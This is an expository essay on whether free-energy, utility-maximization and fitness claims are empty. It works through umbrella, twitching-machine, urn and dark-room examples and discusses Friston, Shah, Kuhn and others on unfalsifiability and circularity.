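# Any behavior is optimal under some model: when free-energy, utility and fitness claims say something and when they do not

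## What an optimality claim says and when it is empty

An optimality claim holds that what a system does is the best available by some measure. A famous one in neuroscience is that organisms minimize free energy, a statistical quantity that stays low as long as an organism senses what its model of the world makes probable. Economics has the claim that agents maximize utility, a number that ranks outcomes from worse to better. Evolutionary biology has the claim that the fittest survive, where fitness measures how well an organism can live and reproduce in its environment. Each claim has critics who call it empty. They argue that nothing an organism, agent or population could do would make it false, so someone who believes it has learned nothing about them.

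Claims about free energy, utility and fitness all have the form "what happens is what scores best by measure M." For free energy and utility, M ranks the things that one system might do or believe, and the system is claimed to settle on the top-ranked option. For fitness, M ranks organisms against one another, and the top-ranked organisms are claimed to be the ones that leave descendants. None of the three terms is enough to define M. The word "utility" leaves open whether the agent likes money, sleep or rain. Free energy can't be computed without a model, and fitness may depend on running speed in one species and drab plumage in another. Whoever makes the claim has to fill in M, and the dispute over whether such claims are empty is mostly about how they do it.

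### The terms, with one example

A person hears a forecast each morning, cloudy or sunny, and decides whether to carry an umbrella. The artificial intelligence textbook section *9.3 Sequential Decisions* uses a similar example to explain what a policy is worth. With a few invented numbers, the example can also illustrate most of the other terms.

A history is the full sequence of observations and actions up to a given moment, such as a cloudy forecast on Monday, carrying the umbrella, rain, and a sunny forecast on Tuesday. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, after every possible history, such as "carry the umbrella when the forecast is cloudy and leave it at home otherwise". A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes or to histories. Suppose a dry walk without the umbrella is worth 10 to this person, a walk with the umbrella is worth 8 in any weather,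 and getting soaked is worth 0. A maximizer picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Those probabilities come from a generative model, which is a joint probability distribution over observations (here, the forecast) and their hidden causes (the weather later in the day). Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, describes such a model as a recipe for producing observations. It consists of a prior and a likelihood. The prior is the probability of each hidden cause before any observation. Suppose it rains one day in five. The likelihood is the probability of an observation given its cause. Suppose the forecast is cloudy on 80 percent of wet days and 20 percent of dry ones. A cloudy forecast followed by rain then has probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and a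 cloudy forecast followed by a dry day has probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. These are equal, so by Bayes' rule the chance of rain after a cloudy forecast is one half. After a sunny forecast it is 1 in 17. Carrying the umbrella (8) therefore beats leaving it (5) after a cloudy forecast, and leaving it (about 9.4) beats carrying it after a sunny one.

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to an observation, and it doesn't depend on anyone feeling surprised. The cloudy forecast has probability 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, so its surprisal is −ln 0.32, or about 1.14. The sunny forecast is more likely, so its surprisal is lower, about 0.39.

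Variational free energy enters when the beliefs a system holds differ from the exact Bayesian ones. Write o for the observation, s for the hidden cause, p(s|o) for the exact Bayesian belief and q(s) for the belief held. Then

F = −ln p(o) + D, where D = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(s|o)].

Free energy, F, is surprisal plus D, the divergence of the beliefs held, q, from the exact ones, p. A pessimist who hears the cloudy forecast and puts the chance of rain at 0.9 has a divergence of about 0.37 and a free energy of about 1.51. Someone who puts it at one half has a divergence of zero and a free energy of 1.14, equal to the surprisal. No belief gives a lower free energy, because D is never negative. This holds because ln x is at most x − 1 for every positive x, so −D = Σ q ln(p/q) is at most Σ (p − q), which cannot exceed zero because both sets of probabilities sum to one. Gershman explains that F is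 useful in practice because it can be computed from q and the generative model without first knowing the exact answer. Lowering F moves the beliefs toward that answer, which may be too laborious to work out directly.

Better beliefs can remove only the divergence. To lower the surprisal, an organism has to act so that it obtains different observations. Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who proposed the free energy principle, and his collaborators call this extension active inference. In *What is value*, Friston, Adams and Montague (2012) replace rewards in the description of behavior with prior beliefs about the states an agent will occupy. A fish "expects" to be in water, and acts so that it is. These probabilities form the preference distribution, which serves as a utility function. Gershman notes that free-energy theorists usually set the utility of an outcome equal to the logarithm of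 its prior probability, and that anyone free to choose the probabilities to suit the utilities ends up with ordinary Bayesian decision theory in another notation. In both frameworks, then, the theorist has to specify what the organism prefers.

Fitness needs two definitions. Realized fitness is the number of offspring an organism actually leaves. Expected fitness is the number its traits and environment dispose it to leave. If a boot crushes one of two identical beetles before it breeds, and the other leaves offspring, they differ in realized fitness but not in expected fitness. Herbert Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" in 1864. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* records that biologists, including C. H. Waddington in 1968, have often exposed the phrase to the charge of circularity by defining the fittest as those that reproduce most.

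### Four different complaints

Critics who call an optimality claim empty may mean that it is true by definition, unfalsifiable, compatible with every behavior, or circular as an explanation. Writers on all sides treat these complaints as interchangeable, although one can apply to a claim when the others do not.

If "fittest" refers to realized fitness, "the fittest survive" is true by definition, because it says only that those who leave the most offspring leave the most offspring. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), by Friston and his co-authors, similarly introduces its principle as "(almost) tautological". But every theorem follows from definitions, and theorems can be highly informative. The angles of a flat triangle sum to 180 degrees, so a surveyor who finds a larger sum between three distant cities learns that the ground is curved. Euclid's theorem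 still holds, because it applies only to flat triangles. The free energy principle also has conditions. According to *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021), it applies to self-organizing systems that can be separated statistically from their surroundings and that keep themselves in a steady state away from equilibrium. Whether a given cell or brain meets those conditions is a question of fact, and the answer could be no.

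A claim is unfalsifiable, or vacuous, if no possible observation would contradict it. Such a claim need not be true by definition. "Somewhere there is a planet made of gold" may be false, yet no finite search could refute it. People also call claims unfalsifiable when they merely lack the right data. For example, a week of sunny days cannot test whether someone carries an umbrella on cloudy days, but the first cloudy morning can. According to *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026), some researchers have denied that active inference is falsifiable because its predictions differ too little from those of other theories. But two theories with the same predictions can both be wrong, and one experiment could refute them together. The similarity prevents the evidence from favoring active inference over its rivals, which is a real defect, but it does not make the theory unfalsifiable.

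A claim that is compatible with every behavior can still conflict with other evidence. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), an essay on AI risk, Rohin Shah points out that even a robot that only twitches maximizes some utility function, and he shows how to construct such a function for any policy. The claim "this robot maximizes utility" therefore excludes no behavior. But if the claim is also about the robot's machinery, an engineer could refute it by opening the robot and finding no stored utilities and no comparison of options. Shah accordingly treats a utility function as informative when the system explicitly represents it, but not when an observer merely attributes it to the system. Free-energy theorists often give up this source of evidence. In *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel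 and Friston (2025) call the inference they ascribe to physical objects a useful fiction that need not correspond to anything the objects literally compute. Their description can therefore be tested only against behavior and whatever else is observable from outside.

The complaint of circularity concerns explanation. Joan Robinson's economics textbook, as quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Joan Robinson's "Introduction to Modern Economics"* (2014), describes utility as whatever makes people want to buy goods, and people as buying goods to enjoy their utility. Friston and colleagues make the same objection to theories of reward, in which behavior maximizes value and value is the quantity that optimal behavior maximizes. A circular explanation can still rest on a testable claim. In Molière's joke, opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. A patient who took opium and stayed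 awake could refute the claim that it has this power, but the claim does not explain why opium makes people sleep. Conversely, a claim that no observation could refute can still explain something. The arithmetical truth that 23 is not divisible by three explains why a parent cannot share 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Elliott Sober similarly holds that the central principle of natural selection may be a necessary truth and still figure in causal explanations.

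Friston and colleagues believe that active inference avoids circularity because the prior beliefs that replace value come from learning and, over longer periods, from natural selection. This answers the complaint only if someone works out the priors from that learning or selection. If a theorist instead infers them from the behavior they are meant to explain, the explanation is still circular.

### Some measure, or a measure named beforehand

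"She maximizes utility" can mean that her behavior is best under some utility function. It can also mean that her behavior is best under a particular function, specified without looking at that behavior. The umbrella example has only four deterministic policies that depend solely on the morning's forecast, so we can easily count how many each claim permits.

| Policy | Expected utility with the numbers above | A utility function that would make it best |
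|---|---|---|
| Carry only when cloudy | 8.96 | The one above |
| Always carry | 8.00 | A soaking is a disaster |
| Never carry | 8.00 | Carrying anything is a great nuisance |
| Carry only when sunny | 7.04 | Shade is pleasant on dry days, and rain on the face even more so |

The claim that some utility function fits permits all four policies, while the claim that the function with values 10, 8 and 0 fits, given the stated probabilities, permits only one. An economist could make an intermediate claim by assuming only that getting soaked lowers a person's utility and that carrying the umbrella lowers it by a fixed amount whatever the weather. The advantage of carrying then grows with the chance of rain, so anyone who carries the umbrella on sunny mornings must also carry it on cloudy ones. This rules out the last policy in the table without specifying any utility values, but only if the probabilities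 stay fixed. An observer who can adjust a woman's beliefs as well as her tastes can still explain that policy by supposing that she takes a sunny forecast as a sign of rain.

"Beforehand" here means independently of the behavior being tested, more than earlier in time. An observer may infer the woman's utilities from what she did in March and use them to predict what she will do in April, because she might not act as predicted. Inferring the utilities from her April behavior and then calling that behavior optimal tests nothing, because the utilities were chosen to fit it.

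Proponents of the free energy principle mostly make the weaker kind of claim, and say so. Millidge and colleagues write that one *can construe* the systems in question as minimizing free energy. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston and his co-authors deny that the principle is a falsifiable theory and say that the falsifiable part is the commitment to a specific generative model. Millidge's thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), agrees that the general principle yields no specific predictions, and calls the modeling choices that do yield them ultimately arbitrary.

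An argument goes wrong when it establishes only that some utility function exists but draws a conclusion that depends on which one. Shah finds this mistake in a familiar argument for fearing advanced AI: a very capable system will look to us like a maximizer of expected utility, and such maximizers are dangerous. The premise shows only that some utility function fits the system's behavior, and one fits the twitching robot's behavior too. The danger comes from utility functions that reward reshaping the world.

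Naming the measure also makes it hard to tell whether a successful or failed prediction is evidence about the general principle. Predictive coding was already a long-standing method in signal processing and a theory of how neural signals avoid redundancy when Friston and his collaborators showed how to derive it from the minimization of free energy. It now serves as a process theory for the principle, a specific, testable account of how a system carries out what the principle describes. In this account, predictions travel down the brain's hierarchy and errors travel up it. Gershman lists what the derivation needs besides the principle: a hierarchical generative model, beliefs that factorize into separate bell curves, a quadratic approximation to the free energy, and minimization by gradient descent. Gershman judges the evidence for the resulting predictions to be ample, but that evidence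 supports the principle and these assumptions together. If the recordings had contradicted the predictions, a theorist could have replaced any of the assumptions and kept the principle.

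## How any behavior can be made optimal

A machine twitches left, right, right, left, and then stops. It has no sensors, stores no goal and cannot compare options. A theorist can still choose a utility function, or a preference distribution, under which this sequence beats every alternative. Realized fitness gives a weaker guarantee. If such machines could reproduce, at least one of them would be the fittest, but it might not be this one.

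### Paying the machine for what it does

Write h for the history so far and a for the next action. The indicator utility is

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The machine's policy is to twitch left at steps one and four and right at steps two and three. The theorist awards a point for each twitch that matches this policy, so the machine scores 4. Two options at each of four steps allow 16 sequences, and the other 15 all score lower. Four of them score 3, six score 2, four score 1, and right-left-left-right scores 0. If the machine had produced right-left-left-right instead, the theorist would have awarded the points for those twitches, and it would have scored 4.

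The construction must be changed when actions affect how long the machine runs. Suppose the policy is to twitch left once and then switch off, which earns 2 points. A policy covers every possible history, including those it never produces, so this one also has instructions for a machine that failed to switch off. A machine that stays on at step two loses the point for that step, but it can earn two more by following those instructions at steps three and four. Its total is then 3 instead of 2, so switching off is no longer optimal. If the theorist awards nothing after the first departure from the policy, the machine that stays on ends with 1 point and the policy is optimal again.

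*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), a study of what goes wrong when an AI system maximizes a flawed substitute for the intended reward, proves that every policy is optimal under some reward function. It also proves that for any deterministic policy, some reward function makes that policy the only optimal one. According to *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah's essay, every object in the universe perfectly maximizes the utility function that gives 1 to the actual consequences of its behavior and 0 to any others. For a stone that rolls into a ditch, that function gives 1 to the consequences of rolling into the ditch and 0 to all others.

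An even simpler method is to make the reward constant. If the machine gets one point for every twitch in either direction, all 16 sequences score 4, so all 16 are optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Their condition is that no switch to a different action leads, on average, to states of higher value, where a state's value is the reward there plus the discounted reward to come. Under a constant reward, all states have the same value, so every policy meets the condition. Researchers who try to infer rewards from behavior still face this problem. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the all-zero reward as an example of why the inference has no unique answer.

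The constant reward also shows that naming a measure beforehand isn't enough. The measure has to rank some of the available behavior below the best. Even if we announced "one point per twitch" before the machine moved, the claim that it maximizes its points would be compatible with anything it did.

It can be hard to see that a reward function doesn't favor any policy over another. Suppose a robot earns 5 points whenever it enters a certain room and loses 5 whenever it leaves. The rewards vary from step to step, but every route that begins and ends outside the room earns zero in total. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* uses a general version of this fact, called potential shaping. It assigns each state a number and rewards each move with the (discounted) number of the new state minus that of the old one. Over a whole history these rewards cancel except for a term that depends on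 the starting state, so they don't affect which policies are best.

The theorist's freedom depends on what the utility function may take into account. Suppose each twitch moves the machine one centimeter along a rail, and the reward depends only on the machine's position after each twitch. The observed sequence, left-right-right-left, takes it to −1, 0, 1 and 0. Left-right-left-right takes it to −1, 0, −1 and 0, and right-left-right-left takes it to 1, 0, 1 and 0. Left-right-left-right does better than the observed sequence if position −1 is worth more than position 1, right-left-right-left does better if position 1 is worth more, and all three tie if the two positions are worth the same. So no reward based only on position makes left-right-right-left the only optimal sequence, but the indicator utility does, because it depends on the history.

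### Expecting what happens

Active inference ranks actions by expected free energy, and the lowest score is best. For a single step, when the agent can see which state it is in, Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, gives the score as

G(a) = KL[P(s|a) || P(s|C)] = Σ P(s|a) ln [P(s|a) / P(s|C)].

Here P(s|a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and P(s|C) is the preference distribution, where C is the agent's preferences. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written as D in the formula for variational free energy. If a theorist sets P(s|C) equal to P(s|a) for the observed action, then G = 0, the lowest possible score.

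We can apply this to the machine by treating the four twitches as one action and the completed sequence as the resulting state. If the preference distribution gives probability 1 to left-right-right-left, that sequence has G = 0 and the other 15 have infinite G. A less extreme distribution, with 0.97 on left-right-right-left and 0.002 on each of the others, still gives that sequence the lowest G, about 0.03 compared with 6.2 for each of the others.

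There is also a recipe for turning any utility function into preferences:

P(s|C) = exp(βU(s)) / Z.

Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add to one, and β is a positive number that sets how strongly the distribution favors high utilities. If an action leads to one state for certain, G = ln Z − βU(s), so the action with the highest utility has the lowest G. With the machine's indicator scores and β = 1, Z is (1 + e)⁴, or about 191. Left-right-right-left has a probability of 0.29 and a G of 1.25. Each lost point raises G by 1, up to 5.25 for right-left-left-right. If utility is constant, the preference distribution is uniform and all 16 sequences have a G of ln 16, or about 2.77.

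Friston and colleagues use a similar construction for agents that act over many steps. They take the policy that is optimal for some reward, calculate the probabilities with which it would move the agent from state to state, and make these the agent's prior beliefs. The agent then selects the action whose observed result is most probable under those beliefs, so it does what the policy would have done. They present this as a way to reproduce optimal policies, but it would work equally well with a policy that isn't optimal for anything of interest, such as the twitching machine's.

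Their demonstration with a toy car shows that a prior can contain much less than this. The car has to park partway up a hill that is too steep for its engine, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The prior specifies only that the car ends the trip at rest in the parking place. The detour follows from that goal and the mechanics of the car and the hill. If the car had driven straight at the hill and rolled back, an observer could have said it was not doing what this prior required. A prior that spells out the whole path could have been written to fit the failed attempt just as easily.

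Friston and colleagues also argue that prior beliefs can specify behavior that no value function can. Behavior that follows a value function of states always moves to a state of higher value, so it can never return to where it started, yet walking, reading and writing all involve circular movement. The argument succeeds against value functions that depend only on the current state, which also could not single out left-right-right-left on the rail. It doesn't show that free energy can describe more behavior than utility, because an indicator utility over histories gives a point for each step around the circle.

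### Counting copies

Suppose machines of this kind can copy themselves, and each copy inherits its parent's sequence. Fitness here means realized fitness, the number of copies a machine leaves. The table compares three machines. The copy counts are invented, and the G values are calculated from the indicator utility with β = 1.

| Sequence | Indicator utility | Constant reward | G | Copies left |
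|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, right, left | 4 | 4 | 1.25 | 3 |
| Left, right, right, right | 3 | 4 | 2.25 | 5 |
| Right, left, left, right | 0 | 4 | 5.25 | 0 |

The left-right-right-right machine made the most copies, so it is the fittest. If the 5 and the 0 were swapped, right-left-left-right would be the fittest, and "the fittest machines leave the most copies" would still be true.

But the theorist can't make the original machine the fittest of these three. The theorist can attach the indicator points to any sequence, but the numbers of copies are observations, and they refute the claim that left-right-right-left is the fittest. Keeping that claim would require changing something else, for example counting copies after a month instead of a week or leaving left-right-right-right out of the comparison. With realized fitness, the general statement is empty, but statements about particular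 machines are not. If the theorist can freely choose the utility function or preference distribution, even the statement that this particular machine is optimal gives no information about it.

### What the complete class theorem covers

Free-energy theorists sometimes cite the complete class theorem, a result from statistics, to support the claim that any behavior is optimal. The theorem is narrower than that claim because it assumes a given loss function, which specifies how bad each action would be in each possible state of the world.

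A decision rule assigns an action, or a probability of each action, to every observation. Its risk in a state is its average loss when that state is the true one. One rule dominates another if its risk is no higher in any state and lower in at least one. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it. A Bayes rule for a prior minimizes the average risk across states, weighted by the prior probabilities.

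The simplest form of the theorem requires a finite number of states. It also requires that the set of achievable risks is bounded from below and contains its lower boundary, so that actual rules attain the best risks. Under these conditions, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior, and every rule that is not a Bayes rule is dominated by one that is.

The proof is geometric. With two states, each rule is a point whose coordinates are its risks in those states. Randomizing between two rules gives the points on the line segment between them, so the achievable points form a convex set. An admissible rule lies on the lower-left edge of that set, where a straight line can touch the set without cutting through it. The slope of the line gives the relative weights of the two states, and these weights, rescaled to sum to one, are the prior.

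*Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory*, a chapter of lecture notes from the University of Washington, has an example that shows how much the theorem rules out. One urn holds 10 red, 20 blue and 70 green balls, and another holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. Someone draws a ball and has to guess which urn it came from. Guessing wrong costs 10 if it came from the first urn and 6 if it came from the second. There are eight rules that don't randomize, since each of the three colors can lead to either guess. Only four of the eight are optimal under any prior:

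| Prior probability of the first urn | Guess the first urn after drawing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | No color |
| 0.15 to 0.55 | Green |
| 0.55 to 0.71 | Green or blue |
| Above 0.71 | Any color |

Green is the strongest evidence for the first urn, blue is weaker and red is the weakest. If guessing the first urn is optimal after red, it is therefore also optimal after blue and green. No belief about the urns makes it optimal to guess the first urn after red and green but not after blue. That rule has risks of 2 and 3.6 in the two states, while guessing the first urn after blue and green but not after red has risks of 1 and 3.6.

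A rule that does worse than another in every state is not optimal under any prior. Suppose a man never carries an umbrella, and loses 0 on dry days and 2 on wet ones. His neighbor never carries one either, but also drops a coin worth 1 down a drain each morning, so his losses are 1 and 3. If the probability of a dry day is λ, the man's average risk is 2 − 2λ and the neighbor's is 3 − 2λ. The neighbor's risk is higher by 1 for every λ, so no prior makes his rule optimal. Dropping the coin becomes optimal only if the observer also changes the losses, for example by supposing that the neighbor values the splash more than the coin. The theorem covers "any behavior" only if the observer can choose the loss function too, and in that case the theorem is unnecessary, because a constant loss makes every rule optimal.

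With infinitely many states, some admissible rules are only limits of Bayes rules. Suppose someone estimates an unknown quantity from several measurements whose noise follows a bell curve. If the prior is also a bell curve, the Bayes estimate is a weighted average of the prior's mean and the mean of the measurements. As the prior widens, the estimate approaches the mean of the measurements but doesn't reach it at any finite width. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) avoids limits by allowing priors to use infinitesimals, numbers above zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. A rule is then admissible exactly when it is optimal among ordinary rules under a prior that gives every ordinary state a positive, possibly infinitesimal, probability.

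Free-energy theorists have stated the theorem in two ways, which differ on who chooses the cost function. In one, Friston and colleagues write that any admissible decision rule, by which they mean "behavior", is optimal for "at least one pair of prior beliefs and cost function". This lets the theorist choose both the prior and the cost function after seeing the rule. But a rule is admissible only relative to a particular cost function. If the theorist may choose the cost function too, every rule is admissible for some cost function, so requiring admissibility doesn't exclude any rules.

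In *Canonical neural networks perform active inference*, Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston (2022) write instead that a suitable generative model with prior beliefs exists "for any pair of admissible decision rules and cost functions". The cost function is fixed first, and the theorist supplies only the model and its prior. This claim is stronger and much closer to the textbook theorem. It doesn't cover the coin-dropping neighbor if a lost coin counts as a cost.

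Isomura and colleagues then infer that any neural network that minimizes a cost function can be viewed as performing Bayesian inference. That doesn't follow without further assumptions. A network that improves in small steps can get stuck at a setting where every small change raises the cost, even though a large change would lower it in every state. Its decisions would then not be admissible. Isomura and colleagues acknowledge a different limitation, that the theorem doesn't specify the form of the generative model for any given network. They therefore work out the model for one class, two-layer networks in which a delayed signal regulates how the connections between neurons change. They assume that neural activity and changes in the connections reduce the same cost, show that this cost equals the variational free energy of a specific model with two-valued hidden states, and test the result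 on simulated mazes. Most of what one learns about these networks comes from this derivation rather than from the theorem.

### Trading beliefs against losses

Even with an admissible rule, behavior doesn't determine the prior and the loss separately. After an observation x, a Bayes rule picks the action a that minimizes

Σ P(s) × P(x|s) × L(s, a),

where P(s) is the prior probability of state s and L(s, a) is the loss from action a in that state. The prior and the loss appear only as a product. If a theorist halves the prior probability of a state and doubles every loss in it, the sum stays the same. Rescaling all the prior probabilities so that they add to one again multiplies the sum for every action by the same number, so the choice doesn't change either.

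In the umbrella example from the previous section, different beliefs and utilities can produce the same behavior. Leaving the umbrella at home on a wet day is 8 units of utility worse than carrying it, and carrying it on a dry day is 2 worse than leaving it. Rain falls one day in five, so multiplying each loss by its probability gives 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 for wet days and 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for dry ones. A woman who thinks rain is as likely as not and loses 3.2 from either mistake gets the same two products, since 0.5 × 3.2 = 1.6. She carries her umbrella on exactly the same mornings as someone who thinks rain is fairly rare but hates getting wet. A person who expects rain one day in a hundred and minds a soaking 99 times as much as carrying an umbrella unnecessarily also carries it on those mornings.

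Because of this trade-off, Friston and colleagues note that the pair of prior and cost function need not be unique. They suggest that replacing cost functions with prior beliefs about how the agent will move between states resolves the ambiguity "in one sense". The agent then has one set of beliefs in place of a prior and a cost function, so the theorist no longer has to decide how much of the behavior each explains. But if the theorist may choose those beliefs freely, the beliefs can accommodate any behavior that the prior and cost function together could.

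Shifting weight between wet and dry days is more limited than choosing any loss function. It changes how much each kind of mistake matters, but it cannot turn a mistake into a success. For example, dropping a coin down the drain loses 1 in both kinds of weather, so it remains a loss under any positive weights.

### A coin toss that no utility function favors

If actions have uncertain results and a theorist must specify the possible outcomes in advance, there may be no utility function that fits the behavior. Suppose someone can take a mug, take a pen, or toss a fair coin to decide between them, and the only outcomes are getting the mug and getting the pen. The expected utility of the toss is the average of the two prizes' utilities, which can't exceed the larger one, so no utility function over these prizes makes the toss strictly better than both. The toss can at best tie with them, when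 the mug and the pen have equal utility. Someone who would pay a cent to toss the coin is not maximizing any utility function over the two prizes and money, provided that more money is better and its value adds to that of the prize.

In active inference, a uniform preference distribution gives each prize probability one half. The toss produces exactly this distribution, so its G is 0. Taking the mug has G = 1 × ln(1 / 0.5) = ln 2, or about 0.69, and so does taking the pen. The toss is strictly best. The reason becomes visible when the score is split into two parts:

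G(a) = −H[P(s|a)] − Σ P(s|a) ln P(s|C).

H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the possible results are. The second part penalizes results that are improbable under the preference distribution and corresponds to expected utility. The entropy part favors actions with uncertain results and has no counterpart in ordinary expected utility.

The toss has the lowest G whenever the preference distribution gives the mug a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. At 0.75, G is 0.14 for the toss, 0.29 for the mug and 1.39 for the pen, so the agent tosses the coin even though it favors the mug by three to one. A theorist can remove this effect by raising β, which pushes the probabilities toward 0 and 1 until the agent takes the mug.

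Once the outcomes are fixed, a person's choices can contradict expected utility theory. Active inference can still make any of the three options the best by adjusting one probability, but it can never rank the toss last, because the toss's G is always ln 2 below the average for the two sure prizes. Expected utility theory also rules out that ranking, so a person who would rather have either prize for certain than take the toss contradicts both theories.

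Some advocates of active inference hold that it contains expected utility theory as a special case, a view that Kuhn calls the subsumption thesis. One of their examples is a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm, a penalty in the other, and a cue elsewhere that reveals which is which. They report that an agent maximizing expected utility ignores the cue. Kuhn replies that such an agent will check the cue, as an active inference agent does, if it evaluates whole plans. If it can't leave an arm once it has entered, guessing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, while checking the cue and then collecting the reward has an expected utility of 1.

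Kuhn's comparison adds a limit on deliberation to expected utility theory. The agent can move away from its initial probabilities, but the penalty for doing so grows with the divergence. The solution weights each state by its initial probability times exp(βU). Kuhn then assumes, as active inference does, that preferences don't depend on the action, which leaves a distribution proportional to exp(βU). When an agent can see which state it is in, choosing the action whose results diverge least from this distribution is the same as minimizing G.

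The preference for tossing the coin depends on Kuhn's assumption that all actions share a single distribution. When each action has its own, the limited deliberator never strictly prefers to toss, because it values a toss between two equally good prizes the same as either prize, and a toss between unequal prizes less than the better one. Kuhn's result therefore connects active inference to a modified form of expected utility theory, but the ordinary form still conflicts with active inference about the coin.

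When the agent can't see the state directly, even the modified form's scores differ from those of active inference, by the expected entropy of the observations given the hidden state. The limited utility maximizer gives more credit than active inference does to actions whose observations would be unpredictable even to someone who knew that state.

The two theories can also disagree because theorists build the preference distribution from the wrong numbers. Kuhn imagines a paraglider choosing between two mountains. One offers a 60 percent chance of reaching a 1-kilometer peak, the other a 40 percent chance of reaching a 1.5-kilometer peak, and failure means falling into a chasm at height 0. If the preference distribution is proportional to the exponential of height, the two actions have equal G, because both have an average height of 0.6 kilometers and both split the probability 60/40 between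 two outcomes. An economist can describe a cautious paraglider with a utility function that rises more slowly at greater heights, and this paraglider strictly prefers the lower mountain. Replacing height with that utility in the preference distribution removes the disagreement. Kuhn doubts that active inference can accept this change, because it would let each agent's subjective tastes into a theory that claims a basis in physics.

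To account for someone who pays to toss the coin, an economist can similarly redescribe the prizes. A mug won on a toss could count as a different outcome from a mug picked off the table, perhaps because the person enjoys the suspense. With the same distinction for the pen, there are four prizes instead of two. A utility function can then rank each item higher when it is won by chance than when it is simply taken, so the person who pays a cent to toss is maximizing utility.

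## The view that a principle fitting every behavior explains none

Critics of the free energy principle argue that its defenders protect it by redescribing what people wanted after seeing what they did, much as the economist can with the coin-tosser. The critics' standard example is a dark, quiet room where nothing happens, so that anyone sitting in it can predict every sensation. If organisms act to keep surprisal low, they should look for such a room and stay in it, but people generally don't. Most of the explanations defenders have offered say that people who leave have some further expectation, and the critics reply that a theorist could find such an expectation for any behavior.

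### A room that surprises some animals

Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) present their disagreement in *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Thornton, the information theorist, asks where the probabilities behind surprisal come from. If they are the frequencies of an agent's past sensations, the dark room is the best place to be, and the principle makes the clear but false prediction that agents will seek one out. If they come from whatever interpretation of the world the theorist attributes to the agent, no behavior conflicts with the principle, and it becomes true by definition.

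Friston, the physicist, replies that surprisal always depends on a model. An invented example shows the difference this makes. A room is always dark, while a meadow presents three scenes equally often. A person's model gives darkness a probability of 0.01 and each meadow scene 0.33, while a cave beetle's model gives darkness 0.97 and each meadow scene 0.01.

| Measure | Dark room | Meadow |
|---|---|---|
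| Entropy of the sensations, with no model | 0 | 1.10 |
| Average surprisal for the person | 4.61 | 1.11 |
| Average surprisal for the beetle | 0.03 | 4.61 |

Minimizing entropy would keep every agent in the dark room, whereas minimizing surprisal would keep the beetle there but send the person out to the meadow. Friston notes that cave-dwelling animals exist, and *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) adds that a bat might expect long periods in a dark room. Friston also concedes that it is a tautology to say dark-room agents can exist only if they can exist, but calls the tautology deliberate.

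Thornton replies that numbers like the person's 0.01 are far too easy to choose. He imagines four robots that film a football match and all minimize surprise, but assign probabilities differently. A pink patch appears in the corner of the picture. The first robot judges colors by how light falls on solid objects, finds pink unlikely, and crashes into a barrier while trying to get a sharper view. The second finds images made of blobs unsurprising and does nothing. The third expects texture and wanders off until it finds a tartan flag. The fourth understands football, recognizes a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees. Thornton could have added a robot for any other response.

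The philosopher Clark thinks the choice is less free than that, because robots that film badly would not survive selection. Friston goes further and holds that in any given environment, a single model has the lowest average free energy and selection would favor it. Clark then asks what fixes the robots' job and the period over which to average, since many species survive in the same wood. Friston answers that the only job is to keep free energy low over time.

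This answer is not enough, because the table gives the beetle in the dark an average surprisal of 0.03 and the person in the meadow 1.11. If only low average surprisal mattered, the person would do better to acquire the beetle's model and move into the dark room, where they would starve. Friston says that creatures which stay orderly only briefly have a higher average surprise, but starvation raises surprisal only under a model that makes starvation improbable. The reason for giving the person such a model is that people with the other kind would die, and the surprisal figures don't contain that fact about survival.

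### Predicting that one will leave

*The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) raises the objection against predictive processing, a family of theories in which the mind's basic aim is to reduce the mismatch between its predictions and its experiences. Pointing out that people in a dark room would get hungry does not answer the objection, because that hunger is easy to predict. Sun and Firestone quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who says that "predicting hunger is not the same as being motivated by it". Someone lying there with closed eyes could foresee growing hungrier and then dying, and make no errors. A theory that appeals only to prediction errors still has to explain why this person would get up.

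Friston had offered a different reply in 2013: people don't expect to occupy dark rooms, so being in one surprises them. Sun and Firestone grant that this solves the problem, since leaving the room makes the prediction come true. But they object to how easily it does so, and compare it with the behaviorist B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain all behavior by reinforcement. Noam Chomsky pointed out that children imitate the sounds of cars and that people talk to themselves when nobody is there to reward them. Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that this was either false, because such activities aren't rewarding in any ordinary sense, or trivially true, because a theorist could say it about any activity.

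"Self-prediction" faces the same choice. The claim that people predict how long they will stay in rooms may be false. If "prediction" is defined loosely enough to make the claim true, it fits every other behavior too. People would dance because they predict that they won't stay still, and give to charity because they predict good deeds.

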